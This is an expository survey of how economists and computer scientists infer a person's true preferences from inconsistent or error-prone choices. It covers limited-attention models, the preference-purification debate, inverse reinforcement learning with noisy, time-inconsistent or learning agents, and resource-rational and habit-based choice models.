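Removing the cornflakes changes the shopper's choice from oats, so the shopper prefers oats to cornflakes. Removing the oats then changes the choice from muesli, so the shopper prefers muesli to oats, and therefore muesli to cornflakes. But whenever cornflakes are in stock, the muesli is in the second aisle and the shopper never picks it, so P* wrongly ranks cornflakes above muesli. Bernheim and Rangel could exclude these choices on the grounds that the shopper misperceived the menu, but they would first have to find out about the aisles.

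This result depends heavily on the assumption about attention. A rival model, "overwhelming choice", in which long menus crowd options out, assumes that anything an agent notices on a long menu, it also notices on a shorter one. The diner must have noticed the fish on the long menu to order it, and so noticed it on the short menu too. Since the diner still ordered chicken from the short menu, the diner prefers chicken to fish. Under this model, the two orders leave the stew unranked. Both assumptions are reasonable, and the diner's orders don't show which is true.

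*Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) tested both models on real choices, along with a "shortlisting" model in which people eliminate options by one criterion and then choose among the rest by another. The data came from two online experiments with members of a social network for knitters. In the first, people chose from all 11 menus of two or more dresses that can be made from a set of four. In the second, they chose from 16 of the 26 such menus that can be made from five ponchos. In the first experiment, 195 of the 277 people chose with perfect consistency, as did 169 of the 336 in the second, and the paper concentrated on the others.

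Even with four options, checking one person's choices against the limited-attention model by brute force would mean trying about 630 million combinations of an ordering and a pattern of attention. Akgün and Gerasimou instead used constraint programming, in which the computer uses each choice to rule out impossible combinations without trying them all. For each experiment, they also simulated 10,000 people choosing at random, to see how easily each model fits behaviour with no preferences behind it.

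| Model | Dresses: inconsistent people fitted | Dresses: random choosers fitted | Ponchos: inconsistent people fitted | Ponchos: random choosers fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited attention | 91.5% | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| Overwhelming choice | 62% | 35% | 62% | 21% |
| Shortlisting | 5% | 1% | 10% | 0.3% |

The limited-attention model fits nearly everybody. In the poncho experiment it fits every participant, but it also fits every random chooser, so its fit there is no evidence that anyone was inattentive. The model fits so easily partly because some menus are missing, which leaves fewer choices that could contradict it.

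A model can also fit a person's choices well and still leave many possible preferences. When the limited-attention model fitted someone's choices in the dress experiment, an average of 1,932 combinations of an ordering and a pattern of attention matched them exactly. Akgün and Gerasimou discarded any combination if there was another with the same ordering in which the person noticed more. This left an average of 8 for dresses and 79 for ponchos. When they instead treated the same people as having one ordering and occasionally making mistakes, an average of between one and two orderings fitted best, and these usually failed to match only one or two choices. The cruder theory of mistakes therefore gives a much more definite account of what people want, but that doesn't make the account true.

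### The rational agent inside the shell

Choices about energy tariffs and coin tosses have an independent standard of correctness. Prices rank the tariffs, and the true odds of a fair coin show that Fiona is wrong. No such standard ranks a mug against a sum of money, or cake against fruit. In these cases latent preferences have to come from the agent's own judgement, and Infante and colleagues argue that the view then assumes, without evidence, that everybody can reason, once free of error, to a complete ranking that doesn't change with the frame. In effect, the view treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts what the agent does.

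Economists don't believe this literally, but Infante and colleagues think preference purification makes sense only if it is true. No psychological theory describes how the inner agent reasons. Psychologists can explain why a cafeteria sells more cake when the cake is at the front, because the display affects what people attend to, and attention affects how much weight they give to taste and health. Calling one distribution of attention correct adds nothing to this explanation. Slow, reflective thinking, which a defender might identify with the inner agent, probably evolved after fast, automatic thinking, to support it. There is no obvious reason to expect slow thinking to produce a coherent set of preferences by itself.

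Infante and colleagues illustrate the problem with Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control. SuperReasoner knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may still find that neither is better, all things considered. If so, he will feel the same pull as Joe towards the more prominent one, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by following it. Joe's choice would then still change with the display even if all his limitations were removed. If SuperReasoner had to complete his ranking anyway, he would have to do it arbitrarily, and it is hard to see how an imaginary person's arbitrary ranking could have been hidden in Joe all along.

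This objection is serious because, even if we accept the definition of latent preferences, an agent may have none that fit it. It doesn't apply to the chess player, whose aim is clear and who only needs to see further ahead.

A similar difficulty arises with Allais's lotteries. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker wanted to help doctors who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. They proposed fitting a model to these answers in which people give distorted weights to probabilities, and then replacing those weights with the true probabilities. In such a model, people choose A and then D because the step from 99 to 100 percent feels larger than the step from 10 to 11 percent. Infante and colleagues ask where the error is. People who answer Allais's questions have just read the probabilities and could repeat them correctly.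 Unlike Fiona, they probably have no false beliefs, though they behave as if they did.

Savage decided that he had made an error. He asked himself whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for ten chances in eleven at $2.5 million, found that he would not, and changed his second answer to match. In an experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck, reported in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, many subjects also revised choices that violated axioms they had endorsed. But Savage resolved the conflict by asking a third question and trusting that answer more than the other two. Someone who trusted the second answer most could have become consistent by changing the other two instead.

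Infante and colleagues don't object to a doctor using a tidied-up version of the patient's answers when a decision is urgent, as long as nobody claims that the patient had those preferences all along. Sugden himself proposes respecting people's choices without looking for preferences behind them.

### Doing without the inner agent

Hausman replied that preference purification does not need an inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. These ordinary facts show that health and appearance matter more to him than sweets, so he would really prefer the fruit.

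Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answer in *‘On the Econ within’* by filling in more of Joe's character. He cares about his health, but he also thinks small pleasures matter and people can be too rigid about their resolutions. In the cafeteria, he weighs all this up and chooses the cake. Later, when he is no longer hungry and sees his waistline in the mirror, he weighs it up again and regrets the cake. But if he had only had enough money for fruit in the cafeteria, he would have regretted that too. If we ask Joe which of these situations brings out his true self, his answer may depend on where he is when we ask.

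Hausman's case would be stronger if Joe felt the same regret everywhere, including at the counter with the cake in front of him. Some people with bad habits are probably like that, and it seems right to say that they prefer not to have those habits. Infante and colleagues show only that we cannot assume this about everyone whose choices conflict.

Another way to avoid the inner agent is to define purified preferences by coherence. Joe's purified preferences are those of a version of Joe whose beliefs, intentions and preferences all fit together, but who is otherwise as much like the real Joe as possible. The real Joe intends to stay healthy, believes this requires choosing fruit, and intends to take the cake. These attitudes don't fit together, but they would if he intended to take the fruit instead. This definition makes no claim about how Joe's mind works, so the lack of a psychological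 theory is no objection to it.

But Joe would also become coherent if he kept the cake and gave up the intention to stay healthy. That is a single change too, so both versions may be equally close to him. Giving up on health might clash with more of his other attitudes, which would make the version that chooses fruit closer, but it might not. One could break the tie by pointing out that health is usually good for people. This is a sensible way to judge what would be good for Joe, but it doesn't show what he prefers.

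Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, argues that the difficulty is general. Even if rationality requires complete and consistent preferences, it doesn't follow that there is a fact about which consistent preferences a person has. Consider someone choosing among three flats who always prefers the one that is better on more counts:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
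| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

Flat D beats C on size and commute, E beats D on size and nature, and C beats E on commute and nature, so the flat-hunter's preferences form a cycle. Thoma grants that rationality requires the flat-hunter to settle on some way of trading off the three considerations. But rationality doesn't determine which way, and the person's existing desires may not either. Until they settle on one, there may be no correct answer about which flat they prefer.

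Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2022), in *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, frame the problem with four axioms. Roughly, normative individualism means that a person's own preferences set the standard for their welfare. Behavioural context-independence means that the preferences people show in their behaviour don't vary with context, and normative context-independence means that the preferences that count for welfare don't vary with it. Consumer sovereignty means that the preferences people show in their behaviour are the ones that count for welfare. All four could hold together if behaviour never varied with context. When behaviour does vary, consumer sovereignty conflicts with normative context-independence, because it implies that the preferences that count for welfare vary too.

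Preference purification keeps normative context-independence and gives up consumer sovereignty. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev argue that this choice has little justification when behaviour depends on context. They call their argument an impossibility result, but conclude only that it might be impossible to find a general strategy for inferring true preferences from incoherent ones. Such inference could still be possible in particular cases that have an independent standard, such as the energy bills.

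### The snack as a mistake

If the workers in Amsterdam had latent preferences between the snacks, a worker who picked an apple a week ahead and took a Mars bar on the day made a mistake on one of the two occasions. Thaler and Sunstein's definition implies that the worker preferred the apple, because it requires complete self-control and taking the Mars bar looks like a failure of it. But projection bias could point to the opposite conclusion, as it does for the woman in labour. Some of the workers who chose fruit just after lunch probably underestimated how hungry they would be when the snack came, so their later choice of a Mars bar is better evidence of what they prefer.

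Projection bias about hunger can't explain the workers who switched even though they were no hungrier the second time. If they gave in to temptation and would say so in any mood, they prefer the apple. The limited-attention model can't help decide this, because it allows only one choice from each menu and the workers chose differently from the same snacks. If a worker, like Joe, weighs health against pleasure differently depending on what is in front of him, he may have no latent preference between the apple and the Mars bar.

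## Inferring preferences with an explicit model of errors

Köszegi and Rabin asked economists to write a single theory of a person's preferences and mistakes. Computer scientists have turned much the same idea into an algorithm, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state of the world, and looks for the policy that collects the most reward over time. IRL instead tries to infer the reward function from observed behaviour.

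To infer a limited agent's preferences, the observer needs a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. An ideal agent's planner always finds the best policy, while a limited agent's planner includes its errors. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the search for the reward function as two loops. The inner loop takes a candidate reward function and works out how an agent with that planner would behave. The outer loop compares the result with what the agent actually did and moves to a candidate that fits better. A Bayesian observer instead gives every candidate a starting probability and raises the probability of those that make the observed behaviour likely.

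If we treat IRL as an account of preference, an agent prefers x to y if x ranks higher under the reward function that best explains its behaviour, given a correct model of its planner. Like the view in the previous section, this account assumes that the agent has one stable ranking. But it treats errors as part of how the agent plans, so it doesn't need to assume that the agent contains a perfect reasoner whose choices are distorted by its psychology.

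Engineers at Google applied the method to 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and Rawat and Rust report that the recommended routes improved by 16 to 24 percent. However, a reward function can be good enough for recommending routes without correctly describing what travellers want. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes imitating an agent, for which any reward function that helps is acceptable, from learning its preferences, which requires the correct one.

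### Random errors

The most common planner in IRL is Boltzmann-rational. It chooses an option a with probability

P(a) = exp(αU(a)) / [exp(αU(a₁)) + exp(αU(a₂)) + … + exp(αU(aₙ))],

where U(a) is the value of the option and the sum covers everything on the menu. When actions have later consequences, U(a) includes the reward the agent expects afterwards. The constant α controls how reliably the agent picks the better option. Suppose fish is worth 3 to a diner and chicken is worth 2. If α is 0, the diner orders each half the time. If α is 1, the diner orders fish 73 percent of the time, and if α is 3, 95 percent. As α grows without limit, the diner always orders fish. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones: if fish were worth 4 instead of 3, the diner with α = 1 would order it 88 percent of the time.

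Some researchers derive this formula from the effort that thinking takes, but it also serves as a simple description of random mistakes. Economists derived the same formula without assuming any mistakes. In their version, the diner always orders the better dish, but the dishes' values vary from night to night for reasons the observer can't see. If these hidden variations follow a particular bell-like distribution, the diner's choices follow the Boltzmann formula exactly. Under either account, a diner who orders chicken 27 percent of the time usually prefers fish, but the chicken orders may be mistakes, or the diner may have good reasons for wanting chicken on those nights.

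Under either account, an agent is always more likely to choose the better option, so an observer will misjudge the preferences of an agent who keeps making the same mistake. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An observer who uses the Boltzmann formula will conclude that this person would rather smoke, and that the chess player who always overlooks the same kind of mate would rather draw.

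One might hope to fix this by treating the smoker as especially error-prone, with a low α. But the formula implies that

α × [U(smoking) − U(not smoking)] = ln[P(smoking) / P(not smoking)].

If the person smokes on 95 days out of 100, the right-hand side is about 2.9. With α = 3, smoking is worth about 1 more than not smoking, and with α = 0.3 it is worth about 10 more. Lowering α makes the supposed preference for smoking stronger, because a very unreliable chooser would need a strong preference to smoke so regularly.

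*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes simulations of more complicated tasks in which fitting α improved the inferences but could not always capture systematic bias. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) state the underlying problem in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*. If the formula fails to predict what people do even when the observer knows their reward function, the observer can't use it to infer that reward function from what they do.

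Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, try to avoid modelling the planner. They observe that methods which maximise likelihood tend to give high rewards to whatever agents do often, even when it is far from optimal. In their method, someone sets an upper limit on how much reward each agent loses through its errors, and the observer keeps every reward function under which all the agents stay within their limits. If the limit is high enough, the smoker's behaviour is consistent with both a preference for quitting and a preference for smoking. Whoever sets the limit also needs some idea of what the smoker wants in order to say how much reward the smoker is losing.

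### Predictable errors

Evans and colleagues keep the random slips and add two possible systematic errors to the planner, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter multiplies a reward d days away by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. With k = 1, $100 now counts as 100 and $110 tomorrow counts as 55, so the agent takes the $100. If both payments are delayed by 30 days, the $100 counts as 100/31, or 3.23, and the $110 counts as 110/32, or 3.44, so the agent prefers to wait for the larger sum. But on day 30 the values are 100 and 55 again, and the agent takes the $100.

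The standard alternative is exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward by the same fraction γ for each day of delay. The agent then always compares 100 with 110γ, however far away the two payments are, so it never changes its mind just because time has passed. Skalse and Abate note that exponential discounting is the only kind with this property.

An agent that will change its mind may or may not foresee the change. Skalse and Abate illustrate both cases with a gym example. Buying a membership costs 1, exercising costs 16 one step later, and the benefits are worth 30 one step after that. Going home is worth 0. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is better than going home. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is worse than going home.

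A naive planner buys the membership, expecting to use it, but then goes home instead of exercising. A sophisticated planner foresees this and never buys it. Skalse and Abate add a resolute planner, which buys the membership and exercises because it sticks to its original plan. All three behave differently despite having the same reward function and discounting at the same rate. An observer who sees someone leave the gym without joining therefore can't tell whether the person dislikes exercise or expects to give up.

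Evans and colleagues write the naive and sophisticated planners as a pair of equations. An agent in state s, evaluating a choice that lies d steps ahead, chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(αEU), where

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + the expected value of EU(s′, a′, d + 1).

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent expects to take there. The planners differ only in how they predict a′. A naive agent assumes that it will still count delays from the present when it chooses a′, while a sophisticated agent knows that it will start counting again from zero.

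### The walk to lunch

Evans and colleagues apply these planners to agents looking for lunch on a grid of streets. The grid has a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two identical donut stores. Alice sets off on the shortest path to the cafe, but it passes the second donut store, and she goes in. Beth takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the donuts. Alice's walk is a poor plan whatever she wants, because the first store was closer if she wanted a donut, and she should have kept walking if she wanted to eat at the cafe.

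To illustrate how such a walk can reveal a preference, suppose that both women have k = 1 and make no random errors. A donut is worth 6, received on arrival, and a meal at the cafe is worth m, received one step after arrival. The first donut store is 4 steps from the start, the second is 5 and the cafe is 7.

At the start, a donut from the first store is worth 6/5 = 1.2 to Alice and the meal is worth m/9. She sets off for the cafe, so m must be more than 10.8. One step from the second donut store, a donut is worth 6/2 = 3 and the meal is worth m/5. She goes in, so m must be less than 15. If Alice is naive, the meal is therefore worth more to her than the donut she eats.

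If Beth is sophisticated, a similar calculation applies to her. Suppose her detour takes 9 steps. From the start, the meal is worth m/11, and this must exceed the 1.2 she could get from the nearest donut, so m is more than 13.2. But m must also be less than 15, or she could have taken the short route without giving in to temptation.

A real observer doesn't know k, the amount of noise, or whether the agent is naive or sophisticated. Evans and colleagues therefore infer all of these together with the agent's utilities and beliefs. They start with equal probabilities across a limited range for each quantity, and then apply Bayes's rule:

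P(agent | actions) ∝ P(actions | agent) × P(agent),

where "agent" means a complete combination of utilities, beliefs, discount rate, noise and type of planner. A computer runs through the combinations and calculates how likely each one makes the observed walk.

The result is usually several possible explanations. Alice may have given in to temptation, or she may make a lot of random errors. If Evans and colleagues allow for false beliefs, she may not have known that the nearer donut store was open. If the noodle shop is closed, Beth may have been heading there by mistake and settled for the cafe when she found out. In that case, her route shows that she likes noodles but little about whether she likes donuts. But if she already knew the noodle shop was closed, her route shows nothing about how much she likes noodles.

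More observations can help. In one example, the same agent eats donuts on two walks and goes to the cafe on one, taking Beth's detour. An observer whose model allows only random error infers that the agent prefers donuts and went to the cafe by mistake. If the model also includes time-inconsistent planners, the observer assigns a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the cafe. Temptation can explain why someone who prefers the cafe would often end up with a donut, but someone who prefers donuts has little reason to take a detour around them. The probability is higher if the observer initially thinks large random errors are unlikely.

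### Comparing the model with human judges

Evans and colleagues had no independent way to check these inferences, so they compared them with people's judgements in three experiments. In the first, 120 people saw two walks that suggested a preference for the cafe, then either Alice's walk or Beth's. They knew that the agent had accurate information about the restaurants, and they rated the plausibility of four explanations from 1 to 3. The highest-rated explanation for Alice's walk was that she gave in to temptation, and for Beth's, that she avoided it. People found it less plausible that the agents wanted variety, a long walk or a donut.

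In the second experiment, 31 people saw a single walk by Alice and 40 saw a single walk by Beth. They were told nothing about the agent's history or beliefs, and wrote their own explanations. Most explanations matched something in the model, such as a false belief that the noodle shop was open or a liking for the second donut store over the first. The three best explanations of each walk were the same for people and the model. For both, false beliefs and ordinary preferences were more plausible explanations than temptation. This may be because, with the numbers above, temptation explains Alice's walk only if the meal's value falls within a fairly narrow range.

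In the third experiment, 50 people judged the agent who ate donuts on two walks out of three, and 54 percent thought it preferred the cafe. This is close to the model's 0.59, but it is weak evidence that people agree with the model, because Evans and colleagues give a margin of error of 7 points either way, which includes an even split. The result does count against the simple rule that people prefer whatever they choose most often, since about half the participants rejected it.

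The experiments show that people use ideas like temptation and false belief to explain behaviour, but not that these explanations are right, because the judges could share the model's mistakes. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority for later work.

The 0.59 also depends on what counts as a preference. Evans and colleagues identify the agent's preferences with its utilities before discounting, which makes impatience part of how the agent plans. Another observer could count impatience as part of what the agent wants. Alice then wanted the cafe when she set out and a donut when she smelled the donuts, and she made no mistake either time. The two accounts can predict exactly the same walks. General proofs show that behaviour alone doesn't identify the reward function. Even someone who knew exactly how Alice would walk in every possible grid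 would still have to decide whether her impatience is an error.

### False beliefs and other limits

Researchers have since written planners for several other kinds of error. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2018) adapts IRL to people with two decision systems, whose goals would be misread by an observer who assumed a single rational system. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains odd behaviour as a result of imperfect memory, and *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) estimates biases in what people attend to. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob et al., 2024) infers both what an agent wants and how much it computes. Its model predicted chess moves, routes and the meaning of utterances at least as well as Boltzmann models did, and its estimates of computation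 tracked players' skill. With such a model, an observer can conclude that the player who misses a forced mate wants to win but doesn't look far enough ahead.

Still, Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of agents with bounded rationality. They also point out that it is hard to tell whether an agent fails because it can't find the best action or because it has false beliefs. One solution is to study agents whose aims are obvious. For example, economists studying professional tennis assumed that a server wants to win the game, and inferred from the direction of the serves what the server believed about their effects. Köszegi and Rabin infer beliefs from bets in a similar way.

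An observer who does not know a person's aims can more easily confuse that person's beliefs with their goals. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a person who wants a robot to reach treasure on a grid and must choose between two short clips of its movements. The treasure is on the right, but the person prefers the clip in which the robot moves left, because they wrongly believe it will leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right. An observer who assumes the person understands the grid will conclude that they value the robot being on the left.

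Marklund and Van Roy propose scoring a clip by the reward collected in it plus the person's own estimate of what will follow:

score = r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T).

The reward function r represents the goal, and V represents the person's beliefs about how well things will go from the clip's final state. If the person is wrong about the grid, the error appears in V rather than r. Similarly, a chess player who likes clips in which she captures the queen may value the capture only because she thinks it will help her win. Marklund and Van Roy prove that under their assumptions, any r and V that fit all the person's choices between clips give the right goal, even when V is mistaken. One main assumption is that some reward function expresses the person's preferences about complete futures, which requires that a stable preference exists. The other is that the person judges each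 clip by imagining how it would continue, which rules out anyone who is swayed by how a clip looks.

### Agents still learning what they like

Most of these planners don't change while the observer watches, but people often don't know at first what they enjoy. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) describe someone who tries many film genres before discovering that they like thrillers most. The early choices that a recommendation system sees reflect the viewer's curiosity or ignorance as well as their taste.

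Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the viewer has a fixed reward function R*, which gives the true value of each option, and learns about it from experience. The observer sees what the viewer chooses but not how much they enjoy it. What the observer can infer depends on how the viewer learns, and the paper considers two models of that learning.

A no-regret learner eventually does as well, on average, as somebody who knew the best option from the start. Its regret after T choices is

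Regret(T) = T × R*(best option) − [R*(a₁) + … + R*(a_T)],

where a₁ to a_T are the options it chose. The learner counts as no-regret if regret divided by T shrinks to zero. It may experiment, even indefinitely, as long as the average cost of doing so disappears.

A Boltzmann learner chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using its current estimate of each option's value in place of the true value. Its estimates become accurate over time, but its choices stay noisy. A viewer who chooses this way eventually knows exactly how much they like each genre and still picks a worse one fairly often.

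Abdel Sadek and colleagues then ask whether the average error of an observer's guesses can shrink to zero as the number of choices grows. They measure error in three ways: whether the observer identifies the best option, how well it predicts the rate at which a Boltzmann-rational agent with the true reward function would choose each option, and how well it estimates each option's value.

| Learner | Best option | Choice probabilities | Value of every option |
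|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Guaranteed | Impossible | Impossible |
| Boltzmann | Conjectured | Conjectured | Guaranteed |

The entries are the same whether the learner faces one repeated choice or moves through different states.

An observer can easily find a no-regret learner's favourite option in a repeated choice by guessing each time that the learner's last choice was the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from following these guesses is at most 1 more than the learner's total regret, so the average loss goes to zero, as the learner's average regret does.

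The rest of the reward function may stay hidden forever, because a no-regret learner need not try inferior options often enough to show how bad they are. Suppose a viewer watches a thriller every night from the beginning. They might like all genres equally, or they might love thrillers and hate everything else. Either way, they have no regret, and the observer sees the same choices. Any estimate of how much they like comedies must be badly wrong in at least one of these cases, and observing them for longer doesn't help.

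A Boltzmann learner keeps choosing inferior options, and picks the worst ones least often. The observer can count how often it chooses each option and use the Boltzmann formula to work out the options' values from those frequencies. Suppose that over many nights a viewer with constant 1 watches thrillers 60 percent of the time, comedies 30 percent and documentaries 10 percent. Thrillers are worth ln(60/30), or about 0.69, more than comedies, and comedies are worth ln(30/10), or about 1.10, more than documentaries. The early choices reflect poor estimates, but they affect the percentages less as the number of nights grows. The observer has to know the constant, and also has to fix a zero point for the values, because the formula gives only the differences between them.

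Anyone who knows the value of every option also knows which is best, so for a single repeated choice, the guarantee for estimating every value implies a weaker version of the conjectures about finding the best option. Unlike the conjectured bounds, the guarantee covers only the time after the learner has tried every option, and it becomes loose when some option is very rare.

Earlier work also found that an agent's learning can be informative about its preferences. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) infers an agent's reward from successive changes in its policy. In experiments in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020), agents that were still learning sometimes revealed more than agents with settled habits, if the observer treated them as learners. These findings are consistent with the impossibility result. A viewer who tries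 comedies and gives them up reveals something about their taste for comedies, but the definition of no-regret also allows a viewer who never tries them.

The guarantees for both learners rest on strong assumptions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a true Boltzmann learner would need perfect estimates of its rewards in the long run, which is unrealistic for a boundedly rational agent. Both learners also have tastes that stay fixed while they discover them, so the results don't cover someone who comes to love opera by listening to it. A no-regret learner must eventually stop making serious mistakes, so if Alice walks past the donut store every day for a year and always gives in, an observer who assumes she is a no-regret learner will conclude that she prefers donuts.

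### The snack with a model of temptation

Random errors in the planner can't by themselves explain why so many more workers in Amsterdam switched away from fruit than towards it. If a worker values the snacks the same way on both occasions, independent errors make the two switches equally likely.

A naive hyperbolic discounter would behave much more like these workers. Suppose a Mars bar is worth 10 when eaten, while an apple is worth 4 when eaten and another 8 the next day, when the worker is pleased to have eaten well. If k = 1, then a week ahead the Mars bar is worth 10/8 = 1.25 and the apple 4/8 + 8/9 = 1.39, so the worker asks for the apple. When the day comes, the Mars bar is worth 10 and the apple only 4 + 8/2 = 8. The worker takes the Mars bar, despite valuing the apple more before discounting (12 against 10).

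On this model, the worker who switched probably prefers the apple. This is less certain for someone who was hungry only on the day, because a person with projection bias could make the same two choices while preferring the Mars bar. An observer could include both errors in the model and use the choices of all four groups to decide how much weight to give each. But inferring a preference for the apple assumes that the worker's impatience is an error. If it is part of what the worker wants, the worker prefers an apple for next week and a Mars bar for today.

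## Preferences as the aims that limited thinking serves efficiently

For the planners in the previous section, researchers added errors by hand, such as hyperbolic discounting. A more systematic approach starts from what an agent can compute. The observer works out how an agent with those abilities would decide if it used them as well as possible, and the agent's errors follow from its limits.

On this view, an agent's preferences are the aims that its way of deciding serves at least as well as any other method it could use, given its limits. Suppose the chess player who overlooks a forced mate has only seconds left, and her way of searching for moves wins as many games as any she could carry out in that time. Her oversight is then compatible with wanting to win. If she wanted a draw, her method would be poor, because she spends all her time looking for wins.

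### The best program for a machine

Faster brains or computers would not remove these limits. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) considers someone who knows exactly how a piece of evidence was produced, as an investor might know how a firm prepares its accounts, and who must use it to work out the best action. Unless one action is best whatever the facts are, no method can always find the best action in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. The proof assumes that P ≠ PP, which is standard in complexity theory. Under the similar assumption that P ≠ NP, even an approximate method that runs this fast can't guarantee better results after every piece of evidence than ignoring the evidence.

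An agent could try to weigh the cost of thinking against its benefits before each decision, but that calculation takes time too, and is often harder than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid this regress by comparing whole programs instead of single decisions. Let V(l, M, E) be the average utility that results when machine M runs program l across a range of environments E. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program is

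l* = the program l, among those M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E).

A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of chess programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected results under tournament rules. That program will still make some bad moves. A program that searched every position to the end would choose better moves but lose on time.

Russell and Subramanian also discuss a machine that reads the addresses on letters and must send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three reading procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn an average of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 per letter. If a letter arrives every six seconds, the best program uses the 5-second procedure. The sorter will misroute some letters that the slowest procedure would have read correctly, but these errors are not evidence against accurate sorting as its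 aim. Its errors would be evidence against that aim if it used the 2-second procedure and then sat idle for four seconds.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the same idea to people. They define the best strategy for a decision as the one that maximises

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the thinking,

where the comparison covers only strategies that a human brain can carry out. The cost depends on how long a strategy takes, how much mental capacity it ties up and what else the person could do with that capacity. A researcher specifies the problem a person is solving, makes assumptions about the available mental operations and their costs, derives the best strategy and compares it with behaviour. If the two differ, the researcher revises the assumptions and starts again.

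Lieder and Griffiths think people don't have to do this calculation themselves, because evolution, learning and development have usually found a good strategy already. The strategy may be very simple. When information is hard to get, for example, Simon's rule of taking the first option that is good enough can be the best strategy, provided the standard adapts to circumstances. So if the man who sells his house for $16,000 wants as much money as possible, he may be doing as well as he can.

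Lieder and Griffiths start from a person's aims and derive a strategy. They present this as a method for studying how people think, not as a definition of preference. To infer preferences, an observer has to work backwards and find the aims for which the person's actual strategy would be best.

### Choosing against a habit

The answer depends on what thinking costs. Bhandari (2026), in *Choice at Finite Capacity*, analyses an agent that has a default habit and pays a cost for departing from it. If p₀(a) is the probability that the agent would choose option a out of habit, and U(a) is the option's utility, the agent picks the probabilities p(a) that maximise

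Σ p(a)U(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) ln[p(a)/p₀(a)].

The first sum is the agent's expected utility. The second measures how far its choices depart from the habit, and is zero if they don't. The penalty for departing is weighted by 1/β, so a higher β means that thinking takes less effort.

At the best set of probabilities, moving a little probability from one option to another can't bring any gain. A small increase in p(a) must therefore be worth the same for every option. That worth is U(a) − (1/β)(ln[p(a)/p₀(a)] + 1), so βU(a) − ln[p(a)/p₀(a)] is the same for every option, which means that

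p(a) = p₀(a) exp(βU(a)) / [p₀(a₁) exp(βU(a₁)) + … + p₀(aₙ) exp(βU(aₙ))].

A commuter can drive over a bridge or through a tunnel. The bridge is quicker this morning, so taking it is worth 1 and taking the tunnel is worth 0. From habit alone, she would take the bridge only 20 percent of the time. If β = 1, the bridge has a weight of 0.2 × e, or 0.544, and the tunnel has a weight of 0.8, so she takes the bridge with probability 0.544/1.344, or 40.5 percent. If β = 2, the bridge's weight rises to 1.478 and she takes it 64.9 percent of the time.

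When β = 1, the commuter usually takes the slower route, but she can't do better. Taking the bridge every time would give her a utility of 1 minus a penalty of ln(1/0.2), or 1.61, for a net loss of 0.61. Following her habit would give her 0.2. Taking the bridge 40.5 percent of the time gives her about 0.30 after the penalty.

An observer who ignored the habit would use the Boltzmann formula, the special case where the habit favours no option. With α = 1, this observer would conclude that the tunnel is worth 0.39 more to the commuter than the bridge, and therefore that she prefers the slower route.

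The habit and the preference can be separated if β varies. Taking the ratio of the two probabilities gives

ln[p(bridge)/p(tunnel)] = ln[p₀(bridge)/p₀(tunnel)] + β[U(bridge) − U(tunnel)].

The habit contributes the same amount at every β, while the preference contributes more as β grows. If the commuter gets more time to think and her habit stays the same, the route she starts taking more often is the one she prefers. We can't infer preferences this way for an agent that acts purely out of habit, because its choices would be the same whatever it wanted.

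### Inattention and a test for it

The commuter's habit, which may look arbitrary, could itself be an efficient response to the traffic. This is the idea behind rational inattention, a theory developed by the American economist Christopher Sims, in which people divide their limited attention as well as they can. Bhandari points out that when someone faces many situations, the default is the person's own average behaviour, which comes out of the same optimisation and so no longer has to be assumed separately.

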